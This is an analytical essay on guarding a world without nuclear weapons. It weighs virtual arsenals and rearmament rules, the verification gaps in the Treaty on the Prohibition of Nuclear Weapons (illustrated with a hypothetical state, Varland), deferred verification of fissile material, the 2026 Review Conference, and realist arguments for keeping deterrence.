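Perkovich and Acton distinguish a virtual arsenal, ready in days or weeks, from a surge capability, which would take months to produce a weapon. Ford distinguishes a deliberate hedge from latent capacity. At least three dozen countries had latent capacity by 1997, and no treaty could remove it without dismantling much of their industry. A deliberate hedge, by contrast, is a policy that a government has to fund and its rivals have to tolerate.

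### Would rearmament deter a violator?

Supporters of a permitted ability to rebuild argue that nobody can erase the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons, so if one state began to rearm, its rivals could do so about as fast. They conclude that no state would start, because it could not expect a lasting monopoly.

The basic knowledge will almost certainly survive, but the ability to build compact modern warheads may not. Scheber (2025) reports in *Responsive Infrastructure* that the United States has not had a fully operational warhead complex since 1989, even though it has an arsenal to maintain.

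It is much less certain that rivals would rebuild at the same speed. Mazarr thought unequal speeds were perhaps the most serious problem with his own proposal. Bukharin, in *A Breakdown of Breakout*, saw the same danger while Russia and the United States still had large arsenals, and wrote that neither must be able to gain an overwhelming advantage by rebuilding quickly. Russia can probably make many more plutonium cores a year, because it regularly remanufactures its warheads while the United States maintains old ones. A treaty could in theory set a common pace, but Ford found it very hard to imagine how, since states start from different, secret designs and each would have reason to get faster.

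A violator would gain a lead even if other countries could rebuild just as fast. Suppose that Varland and its neighbour can each build a first weapon in ten weeks. Varland starts in secret, and the neighbour takes three weeks to find out and two more to decide to respond. Varland has a weapon in week ten and the neighbour in week fifteen, so Varland's monopoly lasts five weeks, as long as its neighbour's delay. If both could build in six weeks, the monopoly would still last five weeks, but the neighbour's warning time would shrink from seven weeks to three. The ability to rebuild quickly is more useful against a country that lacks it. If that country needed a year to build its first bomb, a former nuclear power with a virtual arsenal could rearm long before it finished. The threat to rebuild is therefore most convincing against newcomers, but an enforced zero could not restrain the great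 powers.

Two weeks may also be too little time to decide. David Kay, a former weapons inspector, observed that governments tend to overlook violations when admitting them would force an unpleasant choice, as the Allies did when Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles. Peter Wilson, a defence analyst, doubted that an American president would restart weapons production without an extraordinary threat if many other countries would immediately follow.

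Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international relations, argued that only finished weapons deter, so countries could not deter one another with factories alone. He imagined an aggressor that seizes a city before its victim can rebuild its weapons, then counts on the victim's reluctance to start a nuclear war to recover the city. Missile defences could protect the victim while it rearmed, as Schell hoped. But if the aggressor also had defences, they might stop the few missiles its victim managed to arm. Harald Müller suggested limiting each country's defences so that they could stop far fewer missiles than the other countries had in total, which would work only if those countries rearmed together.

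The argument also assumes that a violator wants a monopoly. Ford pointed out that a state might want the bomb for prestige, or to hold off a neighbour with a much stronger army. Such a state might prefer a world where everyone had rearmed to one where it stayed weak. Ford found that writers on virtual arsenals had paid little attention to this possibility.

South Asia in the 1990s offers a partial test of virtual arsenals. In 1993 James Woolsey, then director of the CIA, judged that India and Pakistan could each assemble nuclear weapons within a very short time, and saw little difference between that and having them assembled. The two countries did not go to war in the next five years, but in 1998 both tested weapons and became open nuclear powers. Their case shows that two rivals able to build weapons quickly may go on to do so. It does not prove that virtual arsenals must turn into real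 ones, because India and Pakistan had no treaty or inspectors to hold them back.

### Inspected sites as targets

The ability to rebuild can deter only if it would survive an attack. Schell wanted states to disperse their weapons plants once rearmament began, but he also wanted inspectors to watch the plants beforehand. Perkovich and Acton objected that inspections would reveal where the plants were, so an enemy could destroy them before states dispersed them. Mazarr conceded that better verification makes a virtual arsenal easier to attack, and was not sure that anyone could solve this problem.

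Ford thought the ability to rebuild an arsenal would be harder to protect than the arsenal itself. An attacker has to find an armed submarine on patrol to destroy it, but can stop a state from rearming a submarine in port by bombing the warhead store, the assembly hall, the missile depot or the port. Hitting one of these may be enough, so the defender has to protect them all.

The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz replied that states could spread their facilities among deep tunnels that would be hard to destroy even with nuclear weapons. Ford was unconvinced, because a state would still have to bring the parts together and deliver the finished weapons. The 2025 strikes on Iran partly support both sides. Conventional weapons crippled its known enrichment plants, but some of its highly enriched uranium may have survived. A great power could protect its ability to rebuild far better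 than Iran could, but most smaller states could not.

### Who may keep a hedge

Perkovich and Acton expected many non-nuclear states to see virtual arsenals as unfair, since the former nuclear powers would keep them to retain some of the deterrent value of their old weapons. Some of these states want disarmament to limit American intervention abroad, and others want it to make Russia and China less assertive towards their neighbours. An ability to build a bomb within two weeks would disappoint both groups. It would also conflict with the principle of irreversibility, which *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* identifies as the fifth of thirteen disarmament steps that the NPT's parties agreed in 2000.

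Schell's plan met similar objections when he published it. Roy McFarlane (1984) reviewed *The Abolition* for a Canadian peace paper and complained that the plan continued the policy of deterrence. Schell also wanted to freeze the political status quo, and a critic in *The New York Review of Books* asked whose status quo he meant and who would preserve it.

Müller feared that virtual arsenals would keep alive the belief that nuclear war could come at any time. The arsenals would also need staff, who would lobby for more money and perhaps for a return to real weapons. He would consider them only as a temporary stage, with a clear plan for dismantling them. The Brazilian diplomat Achilles Zaluar, replying to Perkovich and Acton, was less troubled. He argued that every advanced industrial country would have some ability to build a bomb, and that the former nuclear powers' advantage would fade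 as one generation of experts replaced another. This is a reasonable defence of latent capacity, but a deliberate hedge is meant to stop that advantage from fading. By 2009 Schell himself wanted disarmament to continue "below zero" and to end with a law that made possessing a nuclear weapon a crime against humanity.

The allies of former nuclear powers would have to decide whether to rely on their protectors' ability to rebuild. Perkovich and Acton thought an American virtual arsenal might persuade countries under American protection not to build bombs, but they were less sure that a surge capability would. Waltz expected that no ally would trust a guarantee backed by weapons that did not exist. Drell and Jeanloz disagreed, arguing that a state without a hedge could safely ally itself with a state that had kept one.

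An ally's latent capacity to build nuclear weapons already gives it some influence over its protector. Ford's example is from October 2006, when Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice hurried to Tokyo to reassure Japan after North Korea's first nuclear test. Japan then said it did not need nuclear weapons. At nuclear zero, such a country might turn its latent capacity into a deliberate hedge, and its neighbours might do the same. Many states could then arm at once, a danger Brad Roberts called "wildfire" proliferation. Ford replied that the technology is spreading anyway, so deliberate hedges may be the least bad option for the former nuclear powers.

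### Telling preparation from cheating

Permitted preparations could also conceal a breakout. A state that wanted to rebuild quickly would have to practise, and inspectors would have to tell its exercises from actual rearmament. It might also make components in advance and could hide them almost anywhere. With today's arsenals, a few hidden warheads would make little difference between the United States and Russia, but they could be decisive if nobody else had any.

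Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at the Brookings Institution, would reduce this danger by limiting what a state may keep. In *Thinking About Global Zero*, O'Hanlon (2010) wanted detailed plans for rebuilding but no stocks of fissile material ready for use in bombs. Any such stock that inspectors found would then be a violation. Rebuilding would be slower, because a state would first have to extract the material from nuclear fuel or waste. O'Hanlon expected this to take months, so his proposal is for a surge capability.

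### O'Hanlon's rules for rearming

O'Hanlon wanted the treaty to state when a country could temporarily withdraw and rearm. He set out the fullest version of his rules later that year in Brookings' *The Vision of Nuclear Disarmament* (2010). A proven nuclear violation would justify rearmament, and a strongly suspected one could if inspectors were unable to settle the matter. A country could also rearm if an aggressive state developed an exceptionally lethal biological weapon, or if a major power built up extremely threatening conventional forces. He added that genocide with conventional weapons might be reason enough, but did not include it in his proposed treaty clauses.

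This goes well beyond Schell, who saw the threat to rebuild mainly as an answer to someone else's rebuilding. O'Hanlon thought that outlawing nuclear weapons would be no achievement if it made other kinds of mass killing more likely. He also argued that a state in serious danger would rearm whatever it had signed, so the treaty should set terms for rearming. He opposed starting negotiations until the great powers had largely settled their most dangerous disputes, including those over Taiwan, Kashmir and Russia's neighbours.

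Under O'Hanlon's proposal, a state that wanted to rearm would have to present its evidence to the Security Council, but the Council could not forbid it from rearming. The state would also share its intelligence with a contact group of countries with differing political views, which for the United States might include Brazil and India. The group could publish its own assessment but would have no veto. O'Hanlon wanted the United States to declare in advance that, even if the Council rejected its case, it might rearm under the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter.

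Each state would ultimately judge for itself whether the conditions for rebuilding were met. This avoids the deadlock of an enforced zero, but how strictly the conditions were applied would depend on the government applying them. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist, and under O'Hanlon's rules a similar mistake could bring back nuclear weapons. Russia or China could invoke the clause on conventional forces by pointing to the United States, which by O'Hanlon's account made up nearly half the world's military spending. The longer the list of permitted reasons, the less a state gains by obeying the nuclear ban, because a rival could still lawfully rearm in response to that state's army or biological laboratories.

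## The case for banning first and verifying later

Supporters of a ban would outlaw nuclear weapons now, let law and public disgust change what governments want, and settle the details of inspection when an armed state is ready to disarm. They think governments could wait forever for the conditions described by more cautious writers. O'Hanlon would not open negotiations on eliminating nuclear weapons until the great powers had largely settled their most dangerous disputes, and Perkovich and Acton expected Israel to wait until the Security Council had proved itself.

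Pan Zhenqiang titled his 2009 reply to Perkovich and Acton "Why Not Outlaw Them First?" Governments followed roughly that order with chemical weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned their use but let states keep them and provided no inspectors. States agreed to destroy their stocks under inspection only in 1993, and the United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in 2023. The precedent is encouraging because the declared stockpiles were eventually destroyed, but inspections came almost seventy years after the ban.

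Zia Mian, a physicist at Princeton, argued in the same debate that abolition is a moral and legal question as well as a security problem. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that states must pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith and conclude them. On this view, the armed states are already obliged to disarm and cannot wait until they feel safe. The South African ambassador Xolisa Mabhongo made a related argument about risk when he opened a conference on the ban in November 2026. allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) quotes him as saying that the idea of keeping the weapons for ever and never using them "defies credibility", which, if true, means that waiting is dangerous too.

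The record of earlier bans is mixed. The 1972 convention on biological weapons banned possession but set up no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. The United States had given up its own biological weapons, but it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. In a world without nuclear weapons, a state that fell behind a cheating rival would have no such deterrent.

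Campaigners also point to the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which most states have joined, but not the United States, Russia or China. Many governments outside the treaty stopped exporting mines, which suggests that stigma can influence states that have not joined. But stigma did not keep every member in the treaty. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave, because they feared a Russian attack and thought they needed the mines.

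### What the treaty requires

In July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the United Nations' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (TPNW). It forbids its parties to develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to let another state station them on their territory. Parties also may not help or encourage anyone else to do these things, and must make the banned activities a crime for people under their jurisdiction. Campaigners hope such rules will influence banks, engineers and allied governments before they influence the nuclear-armed states.

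Article 3 covers countries without nuclear weapons. Each must keep any agreements it has with the IAEA when the treaty takes effect for it. A country without a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard arrangement for checking all of a country's declared nuclear material, must start negotiating one within 180 days and bring it into force within 18 months. The article does not require the wider access of the Additional Protocol, but a country that already has the protocol must keep it, which the NPT does not require.

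Article 4 lets an armed state destroy its weapons either before or after it joins. Either way, the state must accept safeguards strong enough to give credible assurance that it has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. An ordinary safeguards agreement gives inspectors little power to search for secret plants, so a former armed state would probably need the Additional Protocol or something like it.

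John Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, called the TPNW a "safeguards debacle", partly because it lets other countries stay on the weaker standard. Brazil, for example, enriches uranium and signed the treaty in 2017 but has long declined the Additional Protocol, and it could keep declining the protocol after ratifying the treaty. Supporters reply that Article 3 sets only a minimum and allows for stricter agreements later. This is true, but after abolition a secret plant in a country that never had a bomb would be as dangerous as one in a former nuclear power.

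### Varland joins the treaty

Suppose that Varland decides to join the treaty before dismantling its two hundred warheads. It deposits its accession with the UN Secretary-General on 1 March 2027, and the treaty takes effect for it ninety days later, on 30 May. It must then immediately take its weapons off operational status. The treaty does not define that term, so Varland could remove the warheads from its missiles or merely change its launch orders. No inspector would have a clear mandate to check which it had done.

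Varland must declare by 29 June that it has nuclear weapons. Article 2 requires a state to declare only whether it has any, so Varland need not reveal how many it has, where it keeps them or how much fissile material it has made. An inspector would want all this information before dismantling began, because without it nobody could tell whether every warhead had been dismantled.

By 29 July Varland must submit a plan, with dates, for the verified and irreversible elimination of its weapons programme. It then negotiates the plan with a "competent international authority", which also verifies the elimination. The treaty leaves the parties to choose this authority. If they have not chosen one when the treaty takes effect for an armed state, the Secretary-General must call an extraordinary meeting to decide what to do. Varland's accession would give the parties ninety days' notice. By comparison,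 a preparatory commission spent four years setting up the inspectorate for the chemical weapons ban before that treaty took effect.

The authority sends the agreed plan to the next meeting of the parties for approval. The next regular meeting opens on 27 November 2028, sixteen months after Varland's plan is due. The treaty sets no time limit for the negotiation and has no rule for what happens if the parties reject the plan. Most parties have no experience with nuclear weapons, and Varland would be unwilling to show them classified details, so they might have to approve a plan they could not fully examine.

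At their first meeting, in Vienna in 2022, the parties gave an armed state up to ten years to destroy its weapons, extendable by up to five. They gave countries that host another state's weapons ninety days to have them removed. The lack of a deadline for destruction was the most important gap in Article 4 that the parties have filled. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) presents the ten-year limit as part of a legal framework for verifiable elimination. Varland is expected to pay for the destruction and the inspections.

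Another gap in safeguards opens after the last warhead is gone. Varland need not start negotiating its new IAEA agreement until it has completed its plan, and the agreement may then take eighteen months to enter into force. If Varland finished in May 2037, full safeguards might not apply until November 2038. In the meantime, it could be running an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant under whatever inspection its plan provided. A careful authority would use the plan to close this gap, but the treaty does not require it to.

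Varland could avoid most of these steps by destroying its warheads before it joined. Foreign inspectors would then never come near a working weapon, and the parties would have no plan to approve. The authority would check afterwards that the programme had ended. South Africa disarmed in a similar order, though under the NPT. It dismantled its six bombs, joined that treaty in 1991 and revealed in 1993 that the bombs had existed. The IAEA then had to reconstruct the programme's history without many of the technical documents, which the government had destroyed. South Africa cooperated and had built only a few weapons. The same work would be much harder in a country that had built thousands.

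If another party suspected Varland of cheating, the two would consult, and a meeting of the parties could offer to mediate. The treaty contains no penalties for violations. Enforcement would therefore fall to the Security Council, where a permanent member could veto action, or to a coalition willing to act without the Council's approval. Supporters of the ban expect stigma to make violations rarer, but stigma would not help against a government that had already decided to cheat.

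### Leaving again

Article 17 allows a party to withdraw on much the same grounds as the NPT, but with twelve months' notice instead of three. A party that is in an armed conflict when the twelve months end stays bound until it is no longer in one. The treaty omits two of the remedies proposed after North Korea left the NPT: barring a state from leaving while in breach, and keeping equipment it acquired for peaceful purposes under inspection after it leaves.

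The longer notice period would help other states only if Varland waited for it to end before starting work on a bomb. The rule on armed conflict is stricter, but states may not obey it, because a country under attack is the most likely to want its weapons back. The landmine treaty has a similar rule, so Ukraine could not lawfully withdraw during its war with Russia. In 2025 it declared that it was suspending the treaty instead. A former nuclear power that was invaded might do the same with the TPNW.

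### Why the drafters left rules unwritten

Critics object that governments without nuclear weapons wrote a disarmament treaty that lacks the means to verify disarmament. The United States, Britain and France stayed away from the negotiations and announced on the day of the vote that they did not intend to join, mainly because they consider nuclear deterrence necessary. The missing verification rules are a secondary objection for countries that share this view. They matter more to a government that would like to disarm but cannot tell what it would be agreeing to.

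Tamara Patton, Sébastien Philippe and Mian, writing from Princeton in 2019, defended the treaty's approach and proposed that its verification system evolve as states joined. Arsenals differ in size, design and secrecy, and outsiders need an armed state's knowledge of its own weapons complex to design inspections. If the drafters had fixed detailed procedures in 2017, they would have had to guess at much of this. Instead, the treaty lets the parties adopt further protocols on verified elimination.

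This is a good reason not to settle every procedure in advance, but a weaker one for having no authority at all, because training inspectors, testing equipment and agreeing how to protect secrets take years whichever state joins first. The drafters could also have supplied the missing definitions without secret knowledge, since listing what an armed state must declare does not require knowing how its warheads are designed.

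Moritz Kütt, a physicist at Hamburg's institute for peace research, worked with Mian on one of the open questions, how long an armed state should have to destroy its weapons. They looked at how quickly states had dismantled warheads and proposed the ten-year limit that the parties later adopted. The limit seems practical, judging by American experience. The United States dismantled more than a thousand warheads in most years of the mid-1990s, and at that rate it could dismantle its present arsenal of about five thousand in roughly five years. The limit allows for a slower pace, but disposing of the plutonium and closing the plants could take considerably longer.

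A complete ban also makes one part of inspection simpler. Under a treaty that allows a thousand warheads, inspectors have to count them and confirm that each is genuine without learning how it works. If the limit is zero, any warhead they find is a violation, and at most sites they only need to show that none is present. In March 2023 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research and several partners, including researchers from Princeton, rehearsed such a check at a former missile base in Menzingen, Switzerland, using radiation detectors to confirm that objects there were not nuclear weapons. This kind of check can show that a particular site has no warheads, but inspectors would still need to know which sites to visit.

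### Measuring the material later

"Deferred verification" can refer to the TPNW's decision to leave inspection rules for later. It is also the name of a method proposed by Pavel Podvig, a physicist at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, for checking how much fissile material a nuclear-armed state has. His method postpones some of the measurements but sets the rules at the start.

Under his proposal, an armed state first declares its total stock of fissile material, including what is in weapons. Inspectors check the civil material and anything else that is not secret. They do not measure material in warheads or in the plants that service them, because the exact amount in a warhead could reveal something about its design. The state keeps this material in a closed part of its nuclear complex, and inspectors monitor what goes in and out. When the state dismantles a warhead, it can melt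 down or reshape the core before handing it over to be measured. Once the state has emptied the closed part, inspectors confirm that nothing remains and compare all their measurements with the original declaration.

Suppose Varland declares 2,000 kilograms of plutonium, of which 800 are in the closed part. Inspectors measure the other 1,200 immediately. Over the next ten years, Varland has to bring out the 800, minus any small losses it can explain. If it brings out only 750, it has to account for the missing 50 kilograms, enough for six bombs. It cannot change its declaration to fit, because it committed to a total before it knew how closely inspectors would examine each batch.

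Varland could still cheat by hiding 50 kilograms and declaring only the other 1,950. Everything it later handed over would match the declaration. To find the missing material, inspectors would have to compare the declaration with records of past production, which often have a margin of error larger than 50 kilograms. Podvig's method therefore tests whether a declaration is consistent but cannot by itself prove that it is complete. Its main advantage is that a state can make a binding declaration while it still has weapons, without revealing their designs.

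Varland could include the method in its plan under Article 4, but the TPNW doesn't require this, and the brief declaration under Article 2 contains none of the figures the method needs. If the parties left the rules open and an armed state didn't declare its stock, inspectors might arrive years later and have nothing to compare their measurements with.

### The first Review Conference

The parties have discussed the missing authority since 2022. Ban Monitor reports that before their third meeting, in 2025, Malaysia and New Zealand led an informal working group whose task included preparing to designate the authority. A United Nations transcript records the two countries presenting the group's report at that meeting. According to the Japanese campaigner Kawasaki (2026), in *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます*, the authority and its techniques were still under discussion in September 2026.

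The first Review Conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, partly to review the action plan that the parties had drawn up in Vienna in 2022 (ICAN's *TPNW First Review Conference*). As it opened, governments were seeking progress on verifying disarmament and helping people harmed by nuclear weapons (Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks*, 2026). At the end, they adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus (Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026).

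The clearest results concern victims. WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that the parties agreed on a programme to match communities harmed by nuclear explosions with offers of help, but put off creating a trust fund. The Japanese newspaper Akahata's *核兵器は人類の脅威 なくす決意新たに* (2026) adds that a special committee will work out how the fund should operate, and that Indonesia will preside over the 2028 meeting.

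Kawasaki's *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ* (2026) lists verification among the subjects on which the conference made progress, but none of the fuller news reports mentions a decision to designate the authority. The conference probably advanced the preparations without settling who would inspect a state like Varland.

By the end of the conference, the treaty had 75 parties and another 26 signatories, together more than half the world's countries. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and all nine boycotted the meeting. *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that the declaration attacked the "fallacy of nuclear deterrence". Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, did not send an observer, although 46 other countries did.

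Melissa Parke of ICAN argued that the conference had nevertheless influenced two of the absent powers. According to WGAU, her examples were that Britain had just opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests and that France had widened its compensation law for people harmed by French tests. Pressure from the treaty's supporters may have contributed to both measures, but they deal with damage from past tests, and a government can compensate victims without wanting its weapons any less. The ban has been in force for almost six years, and no armed state has yet begun the accession that Varland made.

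### Making rearmament slow

The TPNW requires an armed state to eliminate its programme irreversibly as well as verifiably. Irreversibility is the degree to which disarmament has made rearmament slow, costly and politically difficult. It can partly make up for imperfect inspection. Suppose inspectors would take a year to notice that Varland was rebuilding. Its neighbours would have three months' warning if Varland needed fifteen months to make a bomb, but four years' warning if it needed five years.

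Irreversibility offers less protection against warheads that Varland hid before it disarmed, since it wouldn't have to rebuild them. But those warheads would become less reliable over time. Many modern warheads use tritium, a radioactive gas that increases their explosive power, and half of any supply decays in about twelve years. A hidden arsenal would need fresh gas and skilled maintenance, and both would give inspectors more to find. A simple uranium bomb doesn't need tritium and could stay usable for much longer.

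Nick Ritchie, a British scholar of nuclear politics, has argued for "structural disarmament", or dismantling the whole system that produces and justifies nuclear weapons. Under this approach, Varland would close its design laboratories and test sites, move its experts to other work, remove nuclear war from its military plans and end the budgets and careers that depend on the bomb. Its public and politicians would also stop regarding nuclear weapons as a source of safety or status. A later government that wanted to rearm would have to rebuild an institution and win a political argument as well as make a bomb. This links irreversibility to the case for stigma, because changing what a country wants can be harder to undo than demolishing a building.

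It also conflicts with the proposals of O'Hanlon and the early Schell, who want a state to keep the means of rearming. They value a laboratory that stays ready to rebuild warheads, while a supporter of structural disarmament would close it because of that readiness. Such a laboratory would probably also breach the TPNW, which requires states to eliminate or irreversibly convert every facility related to nuclear weapons. But the treaty doesn't define those facilities, and its preamble protects the right to peaceful nuclear energy. Varland could argue that the enrichment plant that once supplied its bombs is now an ordinary fuel plant. If it won, one of the most important parts of its old programme would survive.

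Christopher Ford objects that no disarmament is irreversible, because a state that has built nuclear weapons can learn to build them again. North Korea has shown that even a public act of destruction can be reversed. In 2008 it blew up the cooling tower of the reactor that made its plutonium, in front of television cameras, but it restarted the reactor in 2013 with a different cooling system. In 2018 it invited journalists to watch it blow up tunnels at its nuclear test site, and by 2022 it was restoring them.

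Ford is right if "irreversible" means impossible to reverse, but the other side's argument requires only that disarmament be harder to reverse. A delay of several years would give other governments time to respond, even if a determined state could eventually rearm. South Africa could presumably build a bomb again, but it has not tried to in more than thirty years, and it now belongs to the TPNW. Its political change may explain this better than the loss of its equipment, since it kept some of its bomb material.

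However, delay is useful to a state only if its rivals are slow as well. If Varland demolished its laboratories while a neighbour kept its own, the neighbour would have a lead that no one could quickly remove. Inspectors could confirm that both had demolished their laboratories, but they could not easily confirm that both had dispersed their experts or lost the desire for a bomb. Varland would therefore want its neighbour's disarmament to be hard to reverse before it gave up its own last means of rearming.

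## The case for keeping nuclear deterrence

Frank Miller did not accept the belief behind every arrangement for guarding nuclear zero, that a world without nuclear weapons would be safer than one with them. In his reply to Perkovich and Acton, he asked how eliminating the weapons would make anyone safer. He and other deterrence realists take a bleak view of international politics. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, realists believe that states live in an "anarchic" system, with no government above them. In their view, conflicts of interest never end, and no international authority has both the power and the will to stop aggressors reliably. They conclude that a prudent state looks after itself, if necessary with nuclear weapons.

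Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's secretary of defense, and John Deutch, a CIA director under Bill Clinton, answered Shultz and his co-authors in the *Wall Street Journal* in November 2007. They called abolition "counterproductive" even as an aspiration (quoted in Carnegie Endowment 2009). But according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Rebuttal to Brown and Deutch Op-Ed in the Wall Street Journal*, they thought the United States could safely cut its roughly 8,000 warheads to the lowest number that deterrence required, which was probably far fewer. The Federation complained that they never explained which attack the remaining weapons would deter, and guessed that ten or twenty would be enough.

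### The plan under attack

The best-known plan for abolition came from Global Zero, a campaign founded in 2008 and backed by more than 300 political and military leaders. Under its timetable, the United States and Russia would agree by 2013 to cut their arsenals to 1,000 warheads each. They would then cut to 500 each, while the other nuclear-armed states froze their arsenals and later reduced them in proportion. Between 2019 and 2023, all of them would negotiate a treaty to eliminate all nuclear weapons, with short-notice inspections, and by 2030 they would dismantle the last warhead. Governments never completed the first phase.

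Josef Joffe, the editor of the German weekly *Die Zeit*, and the political scientist James Davis attacked the plan in "Less Than Zero", in *Foreign Affairs* in early 2011. According to Stanford FSI's *Josef Joffe in Foreign Affairs*, they expected the plan to fail as earlier attempts had, because strategic logic and state interest would prevail over wishful thinking. After three of the campaign's leaders replied, Joffe and Davis summed up their case by writing, "you cannot get there from here, and you should not want to."

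These are separate objections. If nuclear weapons prevent great wars, abolition is undesirable even if states could achieve it. If proliferators ignore disarmament and frightened allies build their own bombs, abolition might still be desirable, but states could not achieve it. Some realists add that merely adopting the goal does harm because it diverts effort from more useful work.

### Have nuclear weapons kept the peace?

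Miller pointed out that Europe's great powers had regularly fought one another throughout their history. Even the slaughter of the First World War did not stop them from starting a second, but they stopped fighting one another after 1945. He attributed this change to nuclear weapons, which let the victim of an attack turn the aggressor's victory into a catastrophe, rather than to governments becoming more peaceful.

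In *The Illogic of Zero*, Tertrais (2010) tried to rule out possible causes of peace other than nuclear deterrence. He argued that international institutions cannot be enough, because the League of Nations failed to prevent the Second World War. Trade did not prevent the First World War, which began at the height of an earlier age of globalisation. Democracies may not fight each other, but that cannot explain why the West never went to war with the Soviet Union.

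Global Zero leaders Blair, Brown and Burt were unconvinced. Their *In Support of Zero* noted that the long peace also coincided with the spread of democracy, closer economic ties, new communications technology and smaller gains from conquest. Tertrais's examples show that trade or institutions alone can fail to keep the peace, but not that all these changes together would fail. There is no way to test whether they would have kept the peace over the last eighty years without nuclear weapons.

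Kenneth Waltz went further than Miller or Tertrais in *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, a 2010 exchange with the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan. He claimed that nuclear-armed states had never fought one another, and called this the only proposition in his field to have passed every test. But Soviet and Chinese troops had already fought on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan had fought for more than two months around Kargil, in Kashmir, in 1999. The two countries also exchanged air and missile strikes in May 2025. Waltz also claimed that nuclear-armed states do not launch major conventional attacks on other countries, but the same article counts six American invasions in twenty years, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a larger exception.

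No two nuclear-armed states have fought an all-out war, and in each of these clashes both sides kept the fighting limited. Fear of escalation is a likely reason. But this record does not show that deterrence will last. Lawrence Freedman found it hard to believe that sixty years of restraint could be followed by sixty more. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year since 1945, the world would still have had about a 44 per cent chance of avoiding it until now. At the same rate, a nuclear war would be more likely than not in the next 81 years. The true risk may be much lower, but the absence of nuclear war so far is not enough to show that.

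Some of the danger comes from mistakes, which a threat of retaliation does not prevent. One night in June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused American warning systems to report thousands of incoming Soviet warheads. Blair and colleagues recount that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was about to wake President Carter and recommend retaliation when the alarm was cancelled. Blair, Esin and colleagues (2010) wanted to reduce this risk by cutting arsenals deeply and lowering the readiness to launch, while leaving Russia and the United States able to deter each other. Joffe and Davis used proposals of this kind to argue that campaigners who thought 500 warheads each would preserve stable deterrence had accepted the case for deterrence and disagreed only about numbers. That is a fair point about a halfway stage towards abolition, but it does not address the danger of false alarms.

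Sagan, in his half of *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, did not dispute that nuclear weapons may have helped prevent war between the superpowers during the Cold War. He argued that the choice is now between abolition and a world with many more nuclear-armed states, where terrorists would have more chances to steal or buy a bomb. James Doyle, an analyst at Los Alamos National Laboratory, noted that nuclear arsenals had not deterred al-Qaeda from attacking the United States, Britain or Pakistan. States can stop such groups only by denying them weapons and material, which is easier if there is less of both. Tertrais thought that experts had exaggerated the threat of nuclear terrorism since 1945, and no group is known to have come close to acquiring a bomb. He also noted that terrorists could use material from civil reactors, so abolishing warheads would not remove the danger unless states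 secured that material as well.

Most realists want to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which is awkward for their argument. Perkovich (2008) observed in *Getting to Zero* that people who trusted deterrence would worry less about proliferation. Waltz was consistent, because he thought the bomb makes every government cautious, even a reckless one, and had brought India and Pakistan a prolonged peace. Other realists have to argue that deterrence is reliable among the present nuclear powers but not among the next ones. That may be true, since a new arsenal is often small, poorly protected and close to its enemies, but it means the safety of the present order depends on keeping newcomers out.

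### Would great wars return?

If nuclear weapons have prevented great wars, abolition might bring them back. Tertrais noted that the two world wars, which began before nuclear weapons existed, killed about 80 million people. Waltz wrote that abolition would make the world safe for a third. Joffe and Davis expected population, territory and conventional strength to decide disputes again. Israel would face far more populous neighbours, Pakistan would face India, and Japan and Taiwan would face China without American nuclear protection.

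Modern conventional weapons might deter some of these wars, but Tertrais doubted that they could replace nuclear weapons. Only the United States had enough of these conventional weapons, and Russia or China might bet that Western publics would tire of a long bombing campaign. The threat of being overthrown by an invasion did not deter Saddam Hussein. A nuclear threat is more frightening because the destruction would be immediate and its scale certain.

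Tertrais also credited nuclear weapons with discouraging chemical attacks. Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s but did not fire them at Israel or the American-led coalition in 1991. Egypt used them in Yemen in the 1960s but not against Israel in 1973. These cases are suggestive, although Iraq and Egypt may have had other reasons for restraint. Nuclear weapons also do not deter every chemical attack. In 2018 Russian operatives attempted an assassination in Salisbury, in nuclear-armed Britain, using a nerve agent that later killed a bystander.

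Perkovich and Acton thought it unfair to demand that abolition not increase the risk of conventional war. In their view, the demand assumes that nuclear deterrence never fails and ignores what would happen if it did. Tertrais replied that only a fool would say "never", and that nuclear-armed states merely judge it safer to keep their weapons than to give them up.

That judgment depends on how often wars would happen and how many people they would kill. Suppose, with invented figures, that without nuclear weapons a great-power war would have a 1 per cent chance of breaking out each year and would kill 50 million people. The average toll would be 500,000 a year. Suppose also that nuclear weapons make such a war ten times less likely, but that it would then kill a billion people. The average toll would be a million a year, so the weapons would do more harm than good even though they usually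 kept the peace. If the nuclear war killed 300 million instead, the average would be 300,000 and the realists would be right. Nobody knows the real figures. The example also leaves out the risk that a conventional war after abolition would turn nuclear once both sides raced to rearm, as the economist Thomas Schelling feared.

Sagan accepted that a disarmed world would still have wars. He and the Global Zero leaders expected the shared ability to rebuild nuclear weapons to provide some deterrence, so the world would not simply return to 1939. Waltz's objection to relying on factories for deterrence also applies to this argument.

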